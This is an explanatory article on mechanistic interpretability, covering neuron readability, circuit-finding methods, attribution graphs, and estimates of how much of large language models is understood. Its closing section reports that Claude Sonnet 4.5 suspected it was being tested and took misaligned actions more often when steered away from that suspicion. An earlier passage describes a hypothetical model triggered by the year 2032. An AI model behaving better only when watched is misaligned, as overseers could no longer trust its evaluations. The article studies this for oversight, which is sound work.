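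Keeping the entire shared expert is wasteful, since many of its neurons are also weak on any given token. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. That is still a small share, but about 1.5 times the original figure. If Kimi K3 also needed 12% of its roughly 5 million active neurons, it would use 600,000 per token, about twice as many as the largest Gemma 3 model, with a hundred times the parameters. Kimi K3's real share could be quite different.

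Mixture-of-experts models can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert only tokens from computer code, every neuron in that expert will appear to specialise in code, however it would respond to other text. To check for this, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with k-means, a standard method that puts similar vectors together. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The same may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested that model.

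### Objections and replies

The essay was very popular online, and several prominent researchers thought the reaction excessive. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Christopher Potts said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of the network that adds by turning, said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic idea of how much researchers understand.

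The word "hunch" was fairer in October than it is now. Three weeks after these comments, Tigges and colleagues published measurements that others can repeat, and inneratom-ai has already repeated part of the work and corrected it. Potts's other complaint is harder to answer, because descriptions of single neurons do not explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together, which was a large part of the original difficulty.

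Nanda's assessment also seems reasonable. Arora and colleagues had shown in January that neurons could be as sparse a basis as SAE entries, so some researchers were already returning to neurons before the essay appeared. The essay's claim that most neurons are readable is bolder, and the evidence for it still comes mainly from Goodfire. The Fellows study also supports the claim, but it uses a different approach and a different standard.

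Some researchers accept that neurons are readable but still expect superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that use nearly all their capacity. She argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. GPT-2 small, for example, has 36,864 MLP neurons writing to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions. She also cites a Goodfire method for splitting up a model's parameters, which produced fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If she is right, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need probes, lenses or dictionaries for the residual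 stream.

Cammarata has said that some people took his claims too far. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that he does not consider the result a full solution, and that he sees how much combinations of neurons matter as an open question. The Fellows found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, which suggests that combinations matter a good deal.

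## How the parts of a network combine into circuits

An explanation of a network has to include how its parts act on each other, because labels for every neuron don't determine what the network computes. In the first XOR network, neuron A counts the inputs that are on, and B responds only when both are on. The output A − 2B gives XOR. If the output were A − B instead, the neurons would have the same labels, but the network would compute OR, which is 1 when at least one input is on.

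*Interpretability in the Wild* treats a model as a graph. The nodes are parts of the computation, such as attention heads or neurons, and the edges carry one part's output to another. A circuit is a portion of this graph responsible for a particular behaviour.

### Finding a circuit

The search usually has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a way to score it, such as how strongly the model prefers the right next word to a wrong one.
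2. Measure how much each part or connection affects the score.
3. Prune the ones that have little effect.
4. Test whether the remaining circuit can do the job alone, and whether the model fails without it.

Patching gives the most direct measurement. Path patching, a finer version, changes what one part sends to another and leaves everything else it sends alone. Barez and colleagues describe an automatic method, ACDC, that works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and removing it if the score barely changes. This takes a separate run of the model for every connection, which is slow in a large model. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effects from slopes:

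effect ≈ slope of the score × (original activation − replacement activation)

Attribution patching needs two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, however many connections there are. But it assumes the score changes in a straight line. Suppose the score is max(0, x − 1), and patching changes x from 0 to 3. The slope at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but the score rises from 0 to 2.

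Researchers may look for a circuit that handles a whole task, or only for one that produces the answer to a single prompt. A circuit for one prompt can be simpler because it leaves out the parts used only for other prompts.

### Induction heads

One of the first circuits that researchers found in language models continues repeated patterns. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the next word is probably "Sally". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two attention heads in different layers can make this prediction (treating each word here as one token).

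The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the vector at "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came before. At the second "Aunt", the head in the later layer, called the induction head, searches for positions that follow an earlier "Aunt". It finds "Sally" and makes the model more likely to predict that word next. A model with one layer cannot do this, because when its heads search for a match, the vector at "Sally" does not yet record the previous word.

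The rule works for any two tokens, even if they never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's score.

They also proposed that induction heads explain most of in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. The hypothesis includes looser versions of the rule that match similar words instead of identical ones. They studied 34 transformers during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In-context learning improved sharply at the point in training when induction heads formed. Changes to the architecture that shifted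 when the heads formed also shifted when in-context learning improved, and removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested somewhat larger models on artificial sequences. With all their induction heads removed, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters also got much worse but stayed above chance, so other parts of it must have helped. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

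Researchers can also explain in some detail how these heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that training moves the parameters of a simplified transformer in only 19 dimensions. In the experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head took to appear grew with the square of the length of the text.

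### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The circuit examined in the faithfulness and completeness tests completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small's average preference for "Mary" over "John" corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. One way to get the answer is to find all the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this.

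| Type of head | Role |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | Signals at the second "John" that the name has already appeared, and where |
| Induction | Sends a similar signal, using what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition | Carries the signal to the end of the sentence and turns the name movers away from "John", the subject |
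| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They patched in activations from sentences with three different names, which keep the grammar but remove the information about which name appears twice. Three heads contributed most directly to "Mary". To check whether these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five most strongly favoured tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence these three, and repeated the process back to the input.

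Some of the findings would have been hard to guess. The signal that makes the name movers attend less to "John" mostly carries the position of the first "John", and depends less on the name itself. Induction heads usually predict the next word, but here they help to send this signal. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the score fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. The researchers suspect that the backups exist because GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network.

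Besides having the gaps that the completeness test found, the explanation covers only attention. The researchers left the MLPs running. The model still worked when they removed any single MLP after the first, but it failed when they removed all of those at once.

The explanation predicted a mistake the model makes, which is better evidence that it is right. If the model works by finding the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John's gift made the model wrongly rank "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

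The circuit is now so well known that it can spoil tests of automatic circuit finders. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can list many of the circuit's heads from memory, so an AI agent that reports the right heads may be recalling them rather than discovering them.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are large units that may do several jobs. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which builds circuits out of dictionary features instead. They begin with a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLPs. This model often makes different predictions from the original, so for each prompt they add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, as "error nodes", and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model gives exactly the original output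 on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a "Texas" feature, 1 × 2 = 2 from a "say a capital" feature, and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 6, of which half comes from "Texas" and a sixth, from the error node, is unexplained.

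An attribution graph shows these edges for one prompt, from the input tokens to the predicted word. To measure indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues convert each node's inputs into shares and multiply the shares along each path. If "Dallas" provides 80% of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" provides 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the input to "Austin". With the shares in a matrix A, the sum over paths of every length is

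B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Nodes with little influence on the output can then go. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, but in one graph, for an invented acronym, pruning left 55 nodes. These had a completeness score of 0.70, meaning that about 70% of the input to the important nodes came from features still in the graph. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87.

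### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a transcoder of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or by associating Dallas directly with Austin.

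In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which, together with features for saying a capital, promoted "Austin". The graph also showed direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had grouped related features by hand to make the graph readable, and they settled on these groups before testing them.

They tested the graph by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the two-step route matters, but not that the graph contains everything that matters.

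Another graph suggested that the model plans its rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made the second line end in "habit" instead. Changing these features at other positions had no effect on the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the plan.

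The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture in an hour or two, although checking it can take longer. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public version of the tools for popular open models.

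### What the graphs miss

Because the method holds attention fixed, it can show what information moved between words but not why. On the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph for Claude shows that an earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally". It omits the match between the two "Aunt"s, the step that defines an induction head. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods did better on this example. Anthropic lists a July 2025 follow-up that adds explanations of attention to the graphs.

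Errors can also hide the part of a computation that researchers want to understand. When someone asked for malware in oddly spelled words, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused. Even in a graph that Ameisen and colleagues chose as representative, only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at errors. With a separate transcoder for each layer, 37% traced back to the words of the same prompt.

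The replacement model may also reach the same answer as the original model by a different route. In a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders showed features for "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder compresses each chain of similar features into one, so it did not show this exchange. To measure such differences more generally, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged in later layers. A graph therefore provides hypotheses to test, and most of the confidence in the Dallas example comes from the experiments on Claude itself.

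### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit built from a model's own neurons needs no replacement model. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, looked for such circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 460,000 MLP neurons. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored each circuit in two ways, where "baseline" is the model's score with all the neurons ablated:

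faithfulness = (circuit alone − baseline) / (whole model − baseline)

completeness = (model without the circuit − baseline) / (whole model − baseline)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since the rest of the model shouldn't be able to do the task without the circuit. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to both. Attention kept running as usual, so this is only the number of neurons needed, not the size of the whole mechanism.

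Earlier researchers had found that circuits of neurons were much larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices of method. First, many studies had used the numbers an MLP adds to the residual stream instead of the activations of its neurons. Switching to the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the older method of estimating each neuron's importance was noisy, which explained the rest of the gap. RelP reduced the noise by treating the nonlinear steps as linear when calculating slopes, and it needs one backward pass instead of ten.

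They also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the model. The automatic search found 257 important neurons. They selected 23 by hand with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the answer, but changing those in the "state" group did not. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron was usually enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

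Two methods found the same steps in two different models, which is encouraging. But the researchers knew the six groups when they chose the 23 neurons, and the other 234 may do things that don't fit this explanation. The experiments on the groups are stronger evidence than the match between the lists. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built an automatic system to group and describe them.

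### Networks trained to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the network instead of the method for interpreting it. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

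Researchers pruned sparse and ordinary models to the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, an early MLP produces two numbers. The first is positive for either kind of mark, while the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark comes next. The model could still do the task when everything else was knocked out. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of these connections have other uses.

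Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for two. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 give 0.02, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This unexpected failure in models nobody had simplified is much better evidence for the description of the circuit than a small diagram would be.

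Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, so in this case a bigger network was easier to understand. But the researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they consider it infeasible to build or fully interpret the most capable models this way.

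They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one, by training the two together with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the wrong mark. A similar experiment on another task worked less well.

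*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes an 11-neuron circuit that predicts the word "eat", with a faithfulness of 0.95. Some of its neurons respond to particular words, others track whether a character is hungry, and the rest make "eat" more likely. Both studies, however, concern models that researchers made sparse for the purpose.

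### Several circuits for one behaviour

Different searches can produce different circuits for the same behaviour, each with a respectable faithfulness score. The result depends partly on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that faithfulness scores depend on these choices as much as on the circuit. It also warns that averages can hide failures. For example, a circuit that scores two points too high on half of the sentences and two points too low on the rest has a perfect average despite being wrong on every sentence.

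The choice of sentences matters too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched GPT-2 for the name circuit using several versions of the task, keeping 5% of the connections. A circuit found on ordinary sentences with two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on sentences with extra filler scored 0.33 on the ordinary sentences, higher than the circuit found on the ordinary sentences themselves. These scores come from a fast, approximate search, so they are better evidence about automatic methods than about the 26 heads that researchers found by hand.

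There may also be no small circuit to find. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that 79 attention heads kept about 60% of a model's preference for the right answer. A set of 189 heads did better than the whole model, presumably because some of the other heads lowered that preference, as GPT-2's negative name movers do. The larger set therefore does the task well but doesn't closely match the model's behavior, and the paper acknowledges that it isn't sparse.

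Some of these disagreements are more serious than others. If two circuits use different backup heads to carry out the same steps, both can be partly right, and a fuller account would include all the heads. If one circuit includes a step that identifies Dallas as being in Texas and the other goes straight to Austin, they imply different results when researchers replace "Texas" with "California". Researchers can settle this kind of disagreement by experiment, and in Claude they found both routes.

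### What counts as a circuit

Researchers also use the word "circuit" for quite different things.

| Circuit | Parts | What it explains | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 name circuit | Attention heads | One type of sentence | 26 heads |
| Attribution graph | Features of a replacement model | One prompt | Often hundreds of features after pruning |
| Llama agreement circuit | Neurons | One type of sentence | About 200 neurons |
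| Quotation mark circuit | Neurons and single channels of a sparse model | One coding task | 12 parts, 9 connections |

The sizes are not comparable, because one attention head does far more computation than one neuron. *Interpretability in the Wild* notes that its definition of a circuit is coarser than the one in *Zoom In*, where the parts were features.

The names of the tests have also changed meaning. Arora and colleagues' completeness test is much easier to run than the one in the GPT-2 study because it needs one removal instead of a search through all possible removals, but it could miss gaps like those in the GPT-2 circuit.

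Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that few are small, necessary and sufficient all at once. They want researchers to test every circuit in the same five ways: whether its importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it survives changes of wording and random seed, whether its parts are necessary and sufficient, and whether it helps people predict what the model will do. Nobody has yet compared the two accounts of the Dallas question on these tests, so it is unclear whether 23 neurons in Llama explain more or less than a graph of features in Claude.

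## How much of a large model has been explained

Estimates of how much researchers understand about large language models range from less than 0.01% to about 90%, but the people who gave them were counting different things. The lowest and highest estimates both date from October 2026, so progress over time cannot explain the difference.

### Where the figures come from

The best-known figure, 3%, comes from a podcast interview, In Good Company's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), published on 26 June. The host asked whether interpretability would solve the problem of not knowing how advanced models work. Amodei replied that the field was only at the beginning: "Maybe we now like understand 3% of how they work." He said researchers could find features for complex concepts, such as hedging or a genre of music, but he thought they had found only a small fraction of these features. He said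 they also did not understand how the features interact to produce a model's behaviour. The 3% was a spoken guess and seems to refer mostly to the share of features found. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, later quoted the figure without the remarks about features.

In April 2025, Amodei still wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". By January 2026 he was describing "a great deal of progress", in an essay excerpted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. But the number of features found can't be turned into a percentage, because nobody knows how many there are in total.

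The highest figure is Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. This is a count of parts that an auditor could label. The lowest is Jacob Hilton's response to that estimate, that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article of 19 October. The summary does not include what Hilton counted, so his figure may be no more exact than Amodei's.

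Hilton's employer, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a demanding standard for explanations in *Competing with sampling*. ARC wants explanations that let someone estimate the probability that a model will give a catastrophic answer, across the range of inputs it will face, far better than they could by running the model on random inputs.

Suppose an answer is catastrophic only if it has three properties, each of which occurs in one answer in 1,000. If an analysis of the model and its inputs shows that the properties are independent, the probability that a given answer is catastrophic is one in a billion. A sample of 100,000 answers would contain each property about 100 times, but almost certainly no answer with all three. Someone could label every neuron in a model and still be unable to estimate this probability.

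Researchers could also label most of a model's parts and still have very few complete explanations of its behaviour. Suppose they understand 97% of its neurons, and the other 3% are scattered at random. A circuit of 200 neurons, about the size of the one for subject–verb agreement in Llama, would contain six unexplained neurons on average. The chance that it contained none is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 440. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the unexplained neurons could matter less than the others, but it also leaves out the connections between neurons, which need explaining too.

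Counting behaviours gives different figures again, such as the quarter of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave satisfying insight.

### Putting the explanation in place of the activations

A sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published debate, objected that work at the time "fails to explain much of the performance of models". Researchers can measure this directly for any explanation that is precise enough to produce numbers:

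1. Choose the activations that the explanation describes, such as the residual stream at one layer.
2. Run the model, but replace those activations with the explanation's reconstruction of them.
3. Measure the loss on ordinary text.
4. Work out how much computing power it would take to train a normal model with the same loss.

The last step needs a curve that relates loss to training compute. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0, and normal models trained with a share s of its compute follow

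loss = 1.7 + 0.3 × s^(−0.15)

These numbers are invented, but the curve has a typical shape. No amount of training brings the loss below 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and each further reduction takes much more compute than the last. Solving for s gives

s = (0.3 / (loss − 1.7))^6.67

Many papers instead report "loss recovered", which compares the rise in loss with the damage from wiping out the activations altogether. If a model without them guesses evenly among 160,000 tokens, its loss is about 12, and

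loss recovered = 1 − (loss − 2) / (12 − 2)

The table shows how differently the two measures grade the same explanation.

| Loss with the explanation in place | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 99.8% | 65% |
| 2.1 | 99% | 15% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 0.1% |

In this example, even an explanation that recovers 98% of the loss leaves a model no better than one trained with 3% of the compute.

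An explanation that leaves out a lot of what a model has learned can raise the loss only slightly, because much of it is rarely relevant. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 specialised subjects, each relevant to one token in 100,000, and that learning a subject lowers the loss on its tokens by 3. An explanation that misses half of the subjects raises the average loss by 500 × 3 / 100,000 = 0.015, for example from 2.0 to 2.015.

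### Results for dictionaries and neurons

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq used this measure to criticise sparse autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024). He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of its compute. Studying circuits would mean inserting autoencoders at several layers at once, which could reduce performance further. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) reports that with OpenAI's 2024 autoencoder inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the compute, which is at the top of Bushnaq's range.

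Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, largely agreed with Bushnaq but wanted a second scale for how well people can explain each dictionary entry. Neel Nanda said the criticism seemed true, but that the right curve is hard to find, and he guessed that dictionaries could be useful anyway.

The 10% figure is not the share of GPT-4 that the dictionary explained, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute would still share most of GPT-4's grammar and common knowledge. Some of the drop in performance may also come from the later layers, which were not trained on inputs containing reconstruction errors, rather than from anything missing in the explanation. The measure is most useful for comparing explanations of the same model.

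Simply making dictionaries larger may not be enough. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* fits a curve to the results of dictionaries with W entries for one layer of Google's Gemma 9B:

share of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

By this formula, a dictionary with 16,000 entries leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, one with a million leaves 22%, and one with a billion leaves 19%. The last figure is an extrapolation, but if the trend continues, no dictionary of this kind will leave less than about 19% unexplained.

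Compute-equivalent figures for newer methods seem to be scarce. The closest is the 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues measured after removing a model's weakest neuron activations. On the invented curve, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2.0 is equivalent to losing more than two thirds of the training compute. The real figure depends on the real curve and could be higher or lower. Either way, it covers only the effect of ignoring the weak activations, and the strong ones would still need to be explained.

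The same curve suggests that comparing models at a fixed percentage rise in loss, as inneratom-ai did, can mislead. A model trained with a thousandth of the compute would have a loss of about 2.55. A 2.9% rise in loss would put it level with a model trained with 57% of its compute, while the same rise would put the large model level with one trained with only 31% of its compute. The large model is closer to the lowest possible loss, so the same percentage rise can mean a larger drop in ability.

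To test the neuron descriptions themselves, researchers would have to simulate every neuron from its description at the same time and measure the model's loss. Recovering 73% of the damage from switching off one neuron does not show what that loss would be, because errors in early layers would feed into later ones.

Even a perfect score would not prove that an explanation is good. Copying the activations unchanged would preserve all of the model's performance and explain nothing. An accurate dictionary may also consist of arbitrary units. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes dictionaries for a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. After 20 passes through the training data, the dictionaries were about as accurate as they would get, but those trained from different random seeds agreed no better than random dictionaries would. Their agreement kept rising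 for more than 1,000 passes.

### Inputs that nobody tested

Labels and loss figures come from a particular collection of text and may not hold for other text. Shone and Dunlap say researchers moved away from explaining neurons partly because of a 2021 finding that the explanations change with the dataset.

Four days after Goodfire published its neuron study, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argued that the choice of prompts and documents is of the greatest importance to such results. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text is not enough. The post proposes testing the methods on:

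- made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- strings of random words
- "glitch tokens", which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

The post does not show that Goodfire's descriptions fail on any of these. But the model's developers and users care about some of them a great deal, and a good average on ordinary text gives little information about them.

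Even extensive random testing can leave many errors undetected. If a description is right on all n randomly chosen passages, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 3,000 passages without a mistake, it could still be wrong on about one passage in 1,000, which would be a million errors a day if the model processes a billion passages daily.

This calculation also assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, notes that failures too rare to find by random sampling can become much more likely when the inputs change. In one of his examples, a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Nearly every input could trigger the failure once that year arrives, even if none does today. Hilton argues that examining a model's internals is more promising here than only testing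 its outputs. His team's language model experiments used transformers with one to four layers, so they don't show how well such methods work in a large model.

Some descriptions depend less on the test data than others. Because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, a description of that vector can apply to inputs that nobody has tried, even if the list of inputs that activate the neuron is incomplete. Later layers could still use the vector differently on unusual inputs, so some dependence on the test data remains.

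### Whether AI agents can supply the labour

In the 2024 podcast, the host also asked whether understanding was advancing faster than the complexity of new models. Amodei called keeping pace "one of the biggest challenges in the field". Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

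People could not label every neuron in a large model by hand. Someone who spent ten minutes on each of Kimi K3's roughly 250 million neurons would need about 25,000 working years. But the number of neurons is becoming less of an obstacle to labelling, because AI agents already do this kind of work. Agents ran the experiments and wrote the descriptions in Goodfire's study, and Cammarata wants researchers to test explanations "at agentic scale". At a hypothetical ten cents per neuron, agents could describe all of Kimi K3's neurons for $25 million. Amodei said in 2024 that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion.

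Interactions are harder to cover because the same 250 million neurons form about 31 quadrillion pairs. The two neurons in most pairs probably have little to do with each other, but agents would have to find the pairs that matter, and those can change with the prompt.

Checking the average quality of the labels takes little work, even for a very large model. If people examine 1,000 labels at random and find that 3% are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 4%, whether the model has a million neurons or 250 million. But a random sample is a poor way to find a few important mistakes. If 100 of Kimi K3's labels hid something dangerous, a sample of 1,000 would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of including any.

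The checks also have to be independent of the agents. If one AI model writes the descriptions and a copy of it judges them, the copy may miss the same errors. Agents can repeat published findings from memory, as GPT-5 can with GPT-2's name circuit. Researchers can avoid this by training networks with a hidden trigger or a secret word and measuring how often the agents find it. They can also require agents to predict the result of an experiment before running it, ideally on inputs unlike those the agents used to write their explanations.

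An explanation should also do better than methods that take less work. ARC compares explanations with random sampling, and testingthewaters suggests checking whether an explanation predicts behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Replacing the activations with the agents' whole explanation would test whether the explanation is complete, because any ability they had failed to explain would raise the loss, although a rare one would raise it very little.

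Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability, and millions of fluent descriptions could easily encourage such confidence. How complete the agents' work has to be depends on its purpose. Detecting one behaviour may require understanding only a tiny part of a network, but guaranteeing that the behaviour never occurs would require understanding all of it.

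## What interpretability has been useful for

People found the causes of GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025 through informal analysis, and fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Potts noted that circuits and activations had apparently played no part. He wrote that August that he still had no success story for interpretability in AI safety.

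If a partial understanding of a network is useful, it should let people do something they could not do as easily by studying the model's outputs.

Potts is more positive about using interpretability to build better models. He credits it with a state-of-the-art image classifier in 2013, and says the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, a rival design to the transformer. But he also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability when it leads to improvements like these. By that definition, the informal analysis that explained GPT-4o's sycophancy would count too. The narrower definition, which requires looking inside the model, makes the comparison clearer.

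### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Later in 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the results from the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model. Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of the scenarios. But in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test, so it might have acted differently if it had believed the situation was real.

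Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent the model's suspicion that it was being tested. One simple direction was the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from such directions, it less often mentioned being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved.

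| Model | How often it took the misaligned action |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered along random directions | No increase |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered away from test awareness, most settings | 0–5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered away from test awareness, strongest effects | 8–9% |
| The previous model, without steering | About 11% |

A true misbehaviour rate of up to about 3% is compatible with seeing no misbehaviour in 100 scenarios, so most of the steered settings, taken individually, show little change. The 8–9% rate is a clearer change, though it comes from the most effective of several steering directions.

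Readers of the transcripts could have seen that the score of zero was unreliable, because the model usually wrote down its suspicion. Estimating the real rate of bad behavior from the transcripts would have been much harder. Fewer than 20 scenarios would remain after excluding those in which the model voiced suspicion. Even if it behaved well in all of 20 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as 14%, and it might have had suspicions that it did not mention.

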